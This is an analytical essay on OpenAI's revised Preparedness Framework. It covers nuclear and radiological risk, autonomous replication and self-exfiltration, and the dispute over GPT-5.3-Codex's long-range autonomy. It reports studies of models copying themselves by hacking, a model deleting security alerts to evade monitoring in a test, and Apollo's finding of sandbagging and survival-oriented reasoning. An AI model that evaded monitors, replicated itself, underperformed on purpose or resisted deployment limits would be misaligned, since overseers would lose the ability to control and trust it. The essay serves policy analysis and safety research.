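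The remaining criterion is measurability, which nuclear risk most likely fails, but OpenAI's argument doesn't quite establish this. The criterion requires tests that "closely track" the potential for harm, while OpenAI argues that nobody can *fully* study the subject in the open. OpenAI doesn't fully study biological weapons either. It uses multiple-choice questions, troubleshooting exercises and conversations with experts as substitutes for watching someone make a pathogen, and it still considers biological risk measurable.

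The nuclear tests leave out classified information, which is arguably the part that matters most. If the hardest steps are classified, a model could answer every public question correctly and still be useless to someone building a weapon. A model could also work out something classified, and a tester without a security clearance might not recognise that the answer was right. The public tests could therefore overstate or understate the risk, and adding more questions of the same kind would not fix this.

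This is a good reason to distrust a threshold based only on public information, but it also weakens OpenAI's reassurance about o1 and deep research, which relied on the same information. The criterion allows OpenAI to "construct or adopt" a test, so a test designed and run by the government would meet it. The obstacle is OpenAI's current lack of access to classified knowledge, which can change.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who objected to most of the research tier, accepted the lower status of nuclear risk. That is reasonable for the weapons themselves, because a model would face many more physical obstacles in causing a nuclear explosion than in helping someone grow a known pathogen. Having no threshold at all is harder to justify, since the 2023 framework handled the same difference by treating biology and chemistry as more urgent.

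### Radiological weapons

Neither of OpenAI's main arguments works well for radiological weapons. These weapons need no fissile material. They can use radioactive sources from hospitals and industry, which an attacker might try to steal or buy. Classification is also less of an obstacle. OpenAI tested models on acquiring and dispersing radioactive material with questions it described as unclassified, though potentially sensitive.

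If radiological weapons fail a criterion, severity is the more likely one. A device that scatters radioactive material would probably kill far fewer people than a nuclear explosion, and it is unclear whether it could kill or gravely injure thousands. It might still meet OpenAI's definition through economic damage, for example by making the centre of a large city unusable for years. Radiological weapons might also fail the "net new" criterion, because some attackers could have made a crude device with the tools of 2021.

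OpenAI says little about any of this. It calls radiological weapons a "related but distinct" risk and says that its nuclear work informs its work on them. It will prioritize research on nuclear risks because it thinks they are likely to be much more severe. That is a sensible way to allocate researchers, but it doesn't explain why radiological weapons lost their threshold. They may well qualify for tracking if they can cause severe harm and OpenAI can test for them. If the harm wouldn't be severe, ordinary safety rules could deal with them and they wouldn't need a place in this framework.

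The potential response also fits radiological threats poorly, because it mostly consists of consulting the government over classified information. OpenAI could do much more about these threats by itself. It could rerun its 87 questions on every new model, compare the scores with those of human experts, and bring back specialists to talk with a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

### Anthropic's work with the NNSA

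Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, faced the same problem and sought the government's help. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, was testing whether Claude would reveal sensitive nuclear information. In October 2024, President Biden had issued a memorandum calling on the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI safety in classified settings.

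By August 2025 the partnership had produced a classifier that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and concerning ones. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), it is meant to distinguish, for example, a scientist's questions about reactors from a spy's attempts to learn about weapons.

The classifier's development shows how classified expertise can be useful outside a classified setting. The NNSA drew up a list of signs that a conversation might be dangerous, and the developers based the classifier on that list. They tested it on more than 300 invented prompts instead of real users' conversations, which protected users' privacy. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* describes how the NNSA then checked whether the classifier had judged the prompts correctly. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards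 for AI* reports 96% accuracy in preliminary testing. The company had already begun to use the classifier on Claude's traffic, and planned to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

Anthropic described a difficulty similar to the one OpenAI raised. In an announcement quoted in ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025), it said that the sensitivity of nuclear information makes the risks hard to evaluate "for a private company acting alone". OpenAI used that difficulty to explain why it could not track the risk, although it too promised to engage with national security officials. Anthropic responded by having the NNSA do part of the work.

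The classifier detects dangerous questions, but the 96% figure doesn't measure whether Claude could have given useful answers to them. It therefore doesn't prove that anyone can measure nuclear capability well enough to set a threshold. A few hundred invented prompts are also a small sample compared with what real users might ask, and FedScoop noted that the system could flag innocent conversations. The NNSA's testing of Claude is closer to what a threshold would need, because its staff can recognise correct answers to questions that Anthropic may not be allowed to ask.

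The partnership shows that a developer can get such people to examine its model. The NNSA could support a threshold by putting classified questions to each new model and telling the developer only whether the model was below, near or above an agreed level. This would give the developer a usable result without revealing any secrets. The developer would also depend on the agency's staff and timetable, which would be awkward for a company that releases models every few months. OpenAI could reduce that problem by running its public tests on every model and requesting the classified test only when the scores rose sharply.

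### What has happened since April 2025

OpenAI kept some protections when it moved the category. It trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about building weapons, and says it tests those refusals as part of its safety process. In the deep research card, it also described removing sensitive CBRN material from training data and monitoring its products for CBRN misuse. Outside the Preparedness Framework, it addresses nuclear risk in a document it wrote in 2026 to meet its legal duties.

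Refusal tests measure how often the model declines, whereas the old thresholds were based on how much it could contribute to a weapon. The tests don't show how much it could contribute if someone got past the refusals, or stole the model and trained them away.

Nuclear risk does not appear in the headline findings of several recent OpenAI releases. The introduction to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) singles out cybersecurity and biology as subjects of targeted testing by experts. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) opens with the models' levels in the three Tracked Categories. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) begins with a list of the seven most important things to know about the launch's safety, none of which concerns nuclear or radiological weapons. A fixed set of jailbreak tests for Astra covered "biological, violence, and cybersecurity risks".

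OpenAI may still be testing for nuclear risk. The framework does not require it to publish such results, and it may have good reasons to keep them private. But o1 and deep research are now several generations old, and their scores are weak evidence of what a model like Astra could do.

Lack of access to the government is a weaker excuse than it was. In 2024, experts from the National Security Agency and the Department of Homeland Security were among those who helped the US AI Safety Institute test o1's cyber and biological capabilities, according to NIST, the standards agency that housed the institute. When OpenAI announced a partnership with the US national laboratories in early 2025, it said it expected the partnership to lead to safety collaborations on risks including nuclear and radiological ones, as quoted in Fox Business' *OpenAI announces US National Laboratories partnership*.

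In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory began running OpenAI's models on its Venado supercomputer for research on the nuclear stockpile, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Los Alamos launches OpenAI models on Venado supercomputer* (2025). In December OpenAI signed a memorandum with the Department of Energy that set up a framework for sharing information, as it announced in *US Department of Energy collaboration*.

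Because the weapons laboratories use OpenAI's models, the company now works with many of the people who could test how dangerous those models are. The laboratories' use of the models is not itself such a test. OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026) describes Venado as a resource shared across the NNSA's laboratories, but the evaluations with Los Alamos that it describes were in bioscience.

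This leaves little public record of the three steps that OpenAI promised for every research category. OpenAI said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it was working on threat models, but the framework doesn't explain in detail how a model might contribute to a nuclear or radiological attack. OpenAI's agreements with the government could lead to better tests, but its best-documented tests for nuclear risk all came before the promise. The scores it published also came before the promise, so they can't count as the summaries it promised to share.

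Classified work could explain much of this silence. But OpenAI could disclose that the government had examined a model for nuclear risk, and say whether OpenAI had strengthened any safeguards as a result, without revealing the details of the test or anything else that would help someone build a weapon.

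## Autonomous replication and adaptation

Under the 2023 framework, a model that could survive and copy itself with little human help would have been rated Critical, and OpenAI would have had to stop developing it until safeguards reduced the risk. In 2025 OpenAI moved this capability to the research tier. It also moved nuclear risk there, partly because the best tests would need classified information. Outside researchers have built tests for replication that don't need such information, and models do far better on them than they did in 2023.

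### How OpenAI divided model autonomy

In 2023, replication was part of a category called model autonomy. OpenAI said a model would need autonomy to steal its own weights, improve itself or acquire resources. OpenAI also worried that people could use an autonomous model for large-scale misuse that adapts to its surroundings and evades attempts to shut it down.

A model rated Low could take only single actions on explicit instruction. OpenAI named three successors to the category but didn't match them to the old levels clause by clause, so the pairings below come from comparing the wording of the two texts.

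| Level in 2023 | What the model could do | Place in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | Complete varied chains of actions and acquire resources, for example by renting a server or finishing a paid freelance task | Research: Long-range Autonomy (the chains of actions); Autonomous Replication and Adaptation (the resources) |
| Medium | Complete well-specified coding tasks on small, self-contained projects | None |
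| High | Carry out new, open-ended machine-learning work in a real company's code, as a significant step towards self-improvement | Tracked: AI Self-improvement, High |
| Critical | Survive and copy itself profitably in the outside world with minimal instruction | Research: Autonomous Replication and Adaptation |
| Critical | Copy its own weights out past the security then in place | None by name |
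| Critical | Do AI research with full autonomy, for example by finding and confirming a way to halve the computing power needed | Tracked: AI Self-improvement, Critical |

Only the clauses about AI research kept binding thresholds. OpenAI said that self-improvement poses a distinct risk that is plausible, net new and potentially irremediable, and that the tests for it differ from those for the other two capabilities.

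The High level in the 2023 framework covered only machine-learning work, so a model that was getting better at sustaining itself would go straight from Medium to Critical. OpenAI could have released a model that rented servers and completed paid jobs but fell just short of supporting itself, unless the company forecast that the model would soon reach Critical. An intermediate level would have fixed this gap, but OpenAI instead removed the thresholds for replication altogether.

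The word "profitably" in the Critical clause mattered because a model that earns more than it spends can pay for more copies of itself. Suppose one copy earns $30 a day and its server costs $20. After two days it has saved enough to rent a server for a second copy for a day, and the second copy can then cover its own server costs. A copy that loses money stops running when its funds run out, even if it can hide well.

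### Self-exfiltration

Self-exfiltration means a model copies its own weights to somewhere its developer doesn't control. Under the 2023 framework, this ability alone was enough for a Critical rating, but the 2025 framework doesn't mention it in any of its thresholds.

The cybersecurity thresholds cover some of the same capabilities. A model that could break through strong defences to reach its own weights would probably rate High for automating attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". OpenAI also lists hacking of its own infrastructure among the dangers of a Critical model. But a High cybersecurity rating doesn't halt development, whereas the ability to self-exfiltrate would have halted it under the 2023 framework.

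The old trigger also measured the model against OpenAI's security at the time. If OpenAI guarded its weights poorly, even a model with mediocre hacking skills could have reached Critical, and OpenAI could have reduced the danger by improving its security. The 2025 thresholds refer to well-defended targets in general, so a lapse in OpenAI's own security doesn't bring a model closer to them.

A model might be able to get its own weights without hacking anything. It could be working as an agent inside the company with permission to read the files, or it could persuade an employee to copy them. In 2023 OpenAI sketched a test of whether a model could convince staff to copy GPT weights to a new location. The test belonged to the persuasion category, which is no longer in the framework.

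Parts of the old concern remain in an appendix on safeguards against misaligned models. OpenAI suggests "canary evaluations", in which a model tries to get past simpler, weaker versions of the company's security controls. If the model fails, the real controls should hold. OpenAI also counts an attempt to escape a container (a sealed software environment) as evidence that a model doesn't follow instructions reliably. Both ideas resemble a "weights escape" test in the 2023 sample scorecard, in which a model tried to break through the defences around its own weights. But in the 2025 framework they are only examples of how OpenAI might check its safeguards for a model that has already reached a threshold in a Tracked Category.

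### What the new definition excludes

OpenAI now defines autonomous replication and adaptation as a model's ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources to maintain and expand its operations, and commit illegal activities. Together these must amount to severe harm, and the model must do so "without also utilizing capabilities tracked in other Tracked Categories". The definition applies whether the model acts on instructions or on its own initiative.

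The condition about severe harm is new. In 2023 OpenAI treated a model's escape as dangerous in itself, because an escaped model would be very hard to control and might adapt to attempts to shut it down. A model able to run a thousand copies of itself on freelance income would not meet the 2025 definition unless it could also cause harm that OpenAI defines as severe.

The final clause excludes even more. OpenAI describes its cybersecurity category as a model's ability to help develop tools and carry out operations for attack or defence, so the clause, read literally, rules out any replication that involves hacking, however basic. Breaking into servers is one of the most obvious ways for a model to get computers without paying for them. Stealing its own weights or hiding from a system's administrators would often take similar skills. The clause also affects the "adaptation" in the category's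 name, because a model that retrained itself to perform better would be using a capability from the self-improvement category.

A narrower reading would exclude only skills that reach the High threshold. This makes better sense if OpenAI wanted to avoid covering the same risk twice, since the cybersecurity category requires no safeguards below that threshold. The literal reading leaves a gap between the two categories. For example, a model might spread by breaking into poorly protected servers with hacking skills too weak to rate High in cybersecurity. It would not meet the literal definition of replication either, because it uses hacking to spread. OpenAI doesn't indicate which reading it intends.

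Replication through commerce and deception clearly remains. A model could rent servers, pass identity checks with false documents, raise money through work or fraud, and persuade people to keep it running. To meet the definition, it would have to be capable of severe harm by these means alone, for instance through fraud on an enormous scale. That is possible, but a replicating model that also hacks is much more likely to cause a disaster.

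The exclusion matters less for OpenAI's strongest models than it did in 2025. Astra reached Critical in cybersecurity, so the strictest rules apply to it whether or not it can replicate. The exclusion matters most for a model that is good at earning money and staying online but only moderately good at hacking.

### A worked example

Suppose OpenAI trains a model that can find freelance work, rent servers with its earnings and run copies of itself on them. It can do this without hacking, given only a general instruction to keep itself running. Someone who stole its weights could start it and leave it to run unsupervised.

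In 2023 OpenAI planned to test continually for autonomous replication and adaptation, including during training, and to repeat the tests whenever effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms) more than doubled. The team running the tests would have rated a model with this ability Critical and reported it to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the chief executive and the board, in a monthly report or through a faster emergency process. If leadership had accepted the rating, all three safety baselines, on security, release and further development, would have applied. Only work to make the model safer could have continued until safeguards brought the rating down.

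Delay was possible in 2023 too. Leadership could have disputed the rating, or OpenAI could have relied on its flawed method of testing a model after training it to refuse. But nobody had to write a new rule first. In 2025 the listed response is to "convert" replication to a Tracked Category, which takes several steps:

1. Someone finds the capability. OpenAI doesn't have to test for replication before a release, so this could happen late or by accident.
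2. The finding reaches SAG. The periodic reviews have no fixed interval, and the emergency process is optional.
3. SAG decides that the evidence is sufficient to recommend a change, and leadership agrees.
4. OpenAI decides that replication meets its criteria for tracking. The process could end here, because a model that pays its own bills has not caused severe harm and might not even fit the definition.
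5. OpenAI writes the new rules. It needs a threat model that SAG approves, High and Critical thresholds, tests for them, and a set of safeguards for each level.
6. OpenAI applies the rules to the model. The framework covers new and updated deployments, and it has no provision for reopening earlier ones when OpenAI adds a category. A model released during the first five steps might therefore stay available until its next significant update.

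Until the last step is complete, only a decision by leadership would hold the model back. A determined company could finish all the steps in days, perhaps by reusing the 2023 wording, but none of them has a deadline.

OpenAI's record suggests that updating the framework can take longer than building the next model. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Astra reached that level in cybersecurity while the 2025 version was still in force. OpenAI acted much faster where a threshold already existed. It determined on 7 August 2026 that Astra might have Critical hacking skills, and by 18 August it reported that it had extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools.

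### What tests of replication have found

OpenAI tested replication before it created the research tier. Its system card for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, describes tasks such as loading an open-source language model onto a rented cloud server and writing software to help with fraud. Some tasks included hints or covered only part of the problem. GPT-4o completed some steps but scored 0% on the tasks themselves over 100 trials.

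By February 2025, OpenAI was giving more weight to another part of the autonomy category. It rated its deep research system Medium for autonomy, citing the system's coding skill and its poor results on realistic machine-learning research. The evaluations included tasks related to fraud and acquiring resources, but the summary of the rating didn't discuss replication.

The UK government has the longest public record of results. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, uses a benchmark called RepliBench, which breaks replication into smaller tasks, such as passing the identity checks for a financial service or buying computing power from a cloud provider. The institute tracked 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations over time. These 11 covered obtaining weights, obtaining computers, copying a model onto those computers and keeping access to them.

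The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%. They did best at the early stages, such as getting money and computers, but struggled to install themselves and keep their access.

A model that scores 60% on separate tasks could replicate successfully much less often, because it would have to complete every stage. With a 60% chance at each of four independent stages, it would get through all four only about 13% of the time. The tasks are also simplified, and in the real world a model would have to remain undetected throughout. For these reasons, the AI Security Institute thought that models were unlikely to succeed outside a controlled setting. It also had no evidence of any model trying to replicate without being told to. However, its figures are now more than a year old, and a model that can easily make many attempts doesn't need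 a high success rate.

Other researchers have tested the whole process at once. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), which appeared a month before OpenAI's new framework, reported that existing systems had already crossed the "red line" of copying themselves. Earlier evaluations, which tested the component skills separately, had found models too weak at planning and problem-solving. OpenAI's definition also requires the copy to pay for itself and survive attempts to remove it.

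Persistence is harder to measure than copying. In *SOCK*, Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025) tried to measure both by giving each model one level for its ability to replicate and another for whether its copies persist across different computing environments. They combined task performance into a single "R-score". They believed SOCK was the first formal benchmark of its kind, although RepliBench had come out months earlier.

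In May 2026, Palisade Research's *Language models can autonomously hack and self-replicate* showed agents copying models by hacking. An agent had to find and exploit a flaw in a web application, extract login credentials, and start a working copy of a model on the compromised computer. The copy also received the agent's instructions and supporting software, so it could attack the next machine. The tests covered four kinds of vulnerability.

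| Model running the attack | Weights it copied | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 6–19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | A Qwen model's | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | A Qwen model's | 81% |

Success rates rose from 6% to 81% in a year, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) reports that defenders could not contain the danger by shutting down one infected computer if working copies were already running elsewhere.

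The figures for GPT-5.4 and Claude measure their ability to copy another model's openly available weights, which is a narrower task than self-replication. Both are closed models, and the experiment doesn't test whether either could steal its own weights from its developer. Size is another barrier to self-replication. Qwen3.6-27B runs on a single A100, a common data-centre processor, but a frontier model would probably need many such chips, so fewer computers could hold it.

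Palisade also used machines with known kinds of weakness, and it tested whether agents could replicate, not whether they would try to. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, experts said they worried less about AI running wild than about criminals using agents to automate familiar attacks. This is a fair reading of the experiment, but the risk still falls under OpenAI's framework, whose definition explicitly includes a model that replicates on instruction.

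Every successful copy in the study depended on hacking, so on a literal reading of the exclusion clause, none of this evidence would count towards OpenAI's replication category. It would count towards the cybersecurity category only if the hacking were good enough to reach the High threshold, and breaking into weakly defended machines might not qualify.

### Is the threat model too immature?

OpenAI's argument that the threat model for replication isn't yet "sufficiently mature" for tracking has some merit. The 2023 text explains why a replicating model would be hard to control, but not how it would cause severe harm. Without that explanation, it is difficult to decide where to set a threshold or which safeguards would help. For example, banks might be best placed to stop a model that funds itself through fraud, while cloud companies could do more about one that rents servers under false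 names.

But OpenAI didn't hold self-improvement to the same standard. It tracks that category because, according to its framework, a rapid acceleration in AI research could have "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences". This is also an account of people losing control that doesn't specify the final harm. If it is mature enough to support a threshold, an account in which a model escapes, pays for its own computers and resists removal should be too. Self-improvement is easier to observe, though, because OpenAI can see how much its models speed up its own researchers, but it can't safely release a model to find out whether it survives.

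The exclusion clause also makes the threat model harder to complete. The best-understood ways AI could cause severe harm involve cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the definition excludes both. OpenAI therefore has to work out how a replicating model could do enormous damage without the skills most likely to cause it.

Mowshowitz rejected OpenAI's reason outright in his 2025 review of the framework. He cited the newly released RepliBench as a sign that models were close to replicating, and he thought that defending only against dangers one can describe in detail was doomed to fail. He probably overstated how close models were, given the UK institute's later doubts about real-world success. His objection to waiting is stronger, because a developer can't recall copies of a model that are running on other people's servers.

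The case for waiting has weakened since then. Replication may be the easiest of the five research categories for OpenAI to write a crude threshold for. OpenAI could build a closed network with simulated banks and cloud companies, and treat a model as High if it completed every stage of replication there, even with some hints. This test would miss some dangers and exaggerate others, but the 2023 threshold had no test of the whole process.

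### The three promised steps

The framework includes little about the threat model for replication beyond the definition. OpenAI said in its 2025 announcement that it was developing "advanced capability evaluations" for the research categories.

Some of OpenAI's work in the summer of 2026 would make it harder for a model to escape. In response to a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and to Astra's hacking skills, OpenAI began isolating riskier research work from the internet, so that a single breach would not give a model a way out. It also introduced monitoring for unauthorised access and data theft, among other things. These protections are useful against self-exfiltration, but they are not the threat models or measurements that OpenAI promised for replication.

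Since April 2025, a government institute, academics and an independent laboratory have made the advances in measurement described above. OpenAI can fulfil its promise through partnerships and could adopt RepliBench for its own models.

Readers can no longer count on OpenAI to publish the results of replication tests. Under the 2023 framework, replication was part of a category that OpenAI had to rate. The first system card under the new version, for o3 and o4-mini, reported SAG's conclusions for the three Tracked Categories. OpenAI can still include replication tests in any system card, but it promised to share its research findings only "where feasible". That condition should seldom prevent it from publishing replication results. The GPT-4o card, for example, described the tasks in general terms and gave the score without publishing instructions that would help a model escape.

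## Long-range autonomy and the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

Research categories have no thresholds, so none of them can trigger a binding safeguard by itself. In February 2026, however, whether a binding safeguard applied depended on one of them, long-range autonomy. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding agent and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The framework lists safeguards against misalignment for such models, but OpenAI said it didn't need them for GPT-5.3-Codex because the model lacked long-range autonomy.

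OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as a model's ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, sufficient for a High-level threat such as a cyberattack, without human direction. If the attack depends on tricking people, the model must be able to do that too. The definition includes no number of hours or steps. A model that could write harmless software for a week without help might still not meet the definition if it couldn't complete an attack.

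The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, accused OpenAI of ignoring its own rules and thereby breaking California's SB 53, which has required large AI developers to follow their published safety frameworks since January 2026. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law and that the group had misread the framework, although it conceded that the wording was ambiguous (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

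### Two readings of the same rule

The dispute depends on three passages in the framework. Two are in the entry for High cybersecurity capability, which has one column for risks and another for safeguards. The third is the entry for long-range autonomy, one of the Research Categories.

| Passage | Content | Words in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| High cybersecurity, risk column | A model that can get past sandboxes or monitoring could compromise OpenAI's ability to track all other risks | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" |
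| High cybersecurity, safeguard column | OpenAI requires misalignment safeguards that meet the High standard | "for large-scale internal deployment" |
| Long-range autonomy, potential response | OpenAI requires a misalignment safeguards report | "High or Critical capabilities in any of the Tracked Categories" |

The Midas Project relies on the safeguard column, which it reads as requiring misalignment safeguards for a model that is High in cybersecurity before OpenAI uses it widely inside the company, whether or not the model is autonomous. The column requires misuse safeguards only for external deployment, and misalignment safeguards only for large-scale internal deployment. If OpenAI had wanted to make autonomy a condition too, this was the obvious place to write it. On this reading, the risk column only explains why the safeguard exists.

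OpenAI relies on the risk column, which describes two dangers. Attackers could use the model to automate and scale up their operations, and the model itself could escape OpenAI's controls. OpenAI introduced the second danger with the words "in conjunction with". The next column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which suggests that each safeguard addresses a particular risk. Misalignment safeguards address the risk of escape, so they would be unnecessary for a model that can't act alone for long enough to escape. OpenAI's general method for choosing safeguards supports this reading, because OpenAI identifies the plausible ways a deployment could cause severe harm and then finds a safeguard for each.

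The framework's appendix on misaligned models counts against OpenAI's reading. It lets OpenAI meet the safeguard standard by claiming, based on long-range autonomy tests, that a model can't act autonomously. If only autonomous models needed misalignment safeguards, this claim would be useless, because it would be false of every model that needed them. OpenAI could answer that the appendix is illustrative and covers all the Tracked Categories. But cybersecurity is the only category whose High entry requires misalignment safeguards, so it is hard to see where else the claim would apply.

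The appendix also narrows the practical difference between the readings, mainly to a disagreement about the burden of proof. Even on the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could have argued that GPT-5.3-Codex was safe because it wasn't autonomous. It would have had to make that argument in a Safeguards Report, describe the limits of its evidence, and convince SAG that the remaining risk was small enough. On its own reading, OpenAI could skip the report unless it had reason to think the model was autonomous.

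Several critics denied that the text was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said it didn't look ambiguous to him. Mowshowitz called it unambiguous in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*. He also reported there that Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, had investigated and found the company's explanations unconvincing.

There is good evidence that OpenAI didn't make up the ambiguity about long-range autonomy in February. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, written before the dispute, said that High cybersecurity capability would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards. A footnote added that the safeguards might apply only to models with long-range autonomy, and that the Framework's text wasn't clear. Its author distrusted OpenAI and had no reason to invent an excuse for it. The Midas Project's reading is still the better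 one, mainly because of the appendix.

The timing of OpenAI's explanation is harder to defend. It appeared in a note in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published the day the model was released. OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that the wording could give the wrong impression, and promised to make its intended meaning clearer in future versions. The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing a model it might apply to.

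### Internal deployment

The disputed safeguard concerns OpenAI's own use of the model. If OpenAI broke the rule, it did so when its staff began using GPT-5.3-Codex on a large scale, possibly some time before the public release. Delaying the release would not have fixed the problem if employees had kept using the model.

The framework doesn't define "large-scale", but OpenAI's use of GPT-5.3-Codex probably qualifies. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, the company said the Codex team had used early versions to debug the model's training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. Nolan reported that OpenAI based its defence on autonomy and didn't dispute the scale of internal use.

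Internal use requires different protections from a public release. An agent working on OpenAI's research code may have access to the company's models, training data and monitoring software. Most of the safeguards that OpenAI activated for GPT-5.3-Codex were meant to stop malicious customers, including training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring conversations, and checking the identity of people who often used its advanced hacking capabilities. Identity checks don't prevent harm that a model causes without a malicious user.

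OpenAI acknowledged the internal danger in the system card, which described how a model with strong hacking skills, long-range autonomy and a tendency towards theft or sabotage could plausibly steal its own weights or sabotage research. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had either the tendency or the autonomy. It had also monitored its models' internal work for about five months, and said the results suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex had a low propensity for misalignment.

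But this monitoring was asynchronous, so it checked actions only after the model had taken them. OpenAI conceded that it could not prevent harm in the way that "would be adequate for a Safeguards Report". The framework lists asynchronous monitoring as a possible safeguard, but in support of the claim that oversight "detects and prevents" harm. A system that discovers a theft of weights an hour later has detected the theft but not prevented it. So if the rule applied, OpenAI had admitted that its main internal protection was not enough to satisfy it.

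### Models that were already High in biology

The response listed for long-range autonomy calls for a misalignment safeguards report if a model is High in any Tracked Category, without repeating that the model must be autonomous. Read literally, this required OpenAI to produce misalignment reports more than six months before the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute began. OpenAI first deployed a system that it treated as High in biology, ChatGPT agent, in July 2025. It gave the same rating to later models, including GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which it judged to be below High in cybersecurity.

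That reading probably goes too far. The column lists potential responses to the capability named in each row, so it makes more sense to assume that the model has long-range autonomy as well as a High rating. The framework's entry for High biological capability also requires no misalignment safeguards. The table shows when OpenAI would need a misalignment report or safeguards under each reading, if the response in the autonomy row is binding.

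| Model | Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading | Literal reading of the autonomy row |
|---|---|---|---|
| High in biology only, not autonomous | No | No | Yes |
| High in biology and cybersecurity, not autonomous | Yes, for large-scale internal use | No | Yes |
| High in biology only, autonomous | Yes | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI's leading models had been High in biology since the summer of 2025, so under the last row they already met one of the two conditions for a misalignment report. The only remaining condition was long-range autonomy. OpenAI therefore needed a good way to measure autonomy well before any of its models became High in cybersecurity.

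### How OpenAI judged autonomy

In the system card, OpenAI admitted that it lacked "robust evaluations and thresholding for long-range autonomy" and had relied on proxies, or tests of related capabilities. The only proxy it named was TerminalBench, which tests how well an agent completes tasks through a computer's command line. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy on the proxy evaluations and that internal experts, including SAG, had confirmed this.

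OpenAI didn't say what TerminalBench score would have indicated autonomy. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3% on version 2.0 of the test, well above its predecessor and above the 65.4% of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released the same day. A high score on such tasks doesn't prove that a model could complete a long attack, but it is odd evidence that the model couldn't, because the one proxy OpenAI named showed a large improvement.

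The system card contains other results relevant to autonomy. They come from OpenAI's tests and from two outside organisations, the security company Irregular and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models.

| Test | What the model had to do | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.0 | Complete tasks through a command line | 64% | 77.3% |
| OpenAI's Cyber Range | Carry out whole attacks on a simulated network | 53% of scenarios | 80% of scenarios |
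| Irregular's CyScenarioBench | Plan and execute multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints | Not given | No challenges solved |
| Apollo's sabotage tests | Sabotage machine-learning work when told to | 0.66 out of 1 | 0.88 out of 1 |

The Cyber Range results cast doubt on OpenAI's conclusion. The model solved 12 of 15 scenarios, though one success in 16 attempts was enough to pass each. In one scenario, it had to control a computer through unreliable communication channels, which took sustained coordination and a lot of trial and error. No earlier model that OpenAI observed could do this reliably. OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy" in the same document where it said it had no evidence of the long-range autonomy the dangerous scenario would need.

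Another scenario resembled the danger in the framework's risk column. The model had to break into a machine without setting off too many security alerts. In early attempts it set off so many that the test stopped it from finishing. It then found a key left in a log, used it to enter the alert system, and deleted the alerts. After OpenAI closed this unintended route, the model kept trying similar tricks and failed the scenario. The episode shows some ability to get past monitoring, but it isn't evidence of misalignment, because the model was following instructions to evade a simulated defence.

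The strongest evidence for OpenAI's position came from Irregular. GPT-5.3-Codex solved nothing on CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can make decisions, respect constraints and recover from mistakes over many stages. In Irregular's other challenges, the model sometimes stopped before it had solved the task, often because it asked for hints or gave up against its instructions, and the testers had to restart it. A model that needs this help is unlikely to carry out a long attack without human direction. OpenAI could have used these results to make a reasonable case, but its passage on long-range autonomy doesn't cite them.

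Even this case would have had gaps. OpenAI's definition includes tricking people when an attack requires it, and none of the Cyber Range scenarios involved this. Apollo also found that the model sometimes sandbagged on questions in subjects such as biology and chemistry, and in some cases reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Apollo noted that the model's gains in sabotage could weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model can't do. Its sabotage tasks were short and sandboxed, so they don't show that the model could work undetected for long, but Apollo's warning still applies to an argument from lack of autonomy.

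OpenAI's own definitions also make it hard to see how it could be confident that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. A model can reach High in cybersecurity by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, and OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability. A model with this ability would be very close to having long-range autonomy, since it could carry out a High-level attack without human direction. Such a model could still lack long-range autonomy if the missing part was social engineering or if the attacks in question were short.

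### Independent measures of task length

Experts at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, had early access to GPT-5.3-Codex and used it to look for unknown software bugs. According to the system card, the model was still finding new results after "tens of hours of analysis" and at least 50 million tokens of text. Compaction made this possible by shortening the record of earlier work so that the model could continue beyond its normal memory limit.

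CAISI's observation measures running time. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, instead estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes about half the time. A model could run for 30 hours on a job that an expert would finish in three, so CAISI's observation can't be converted into a time horizon.

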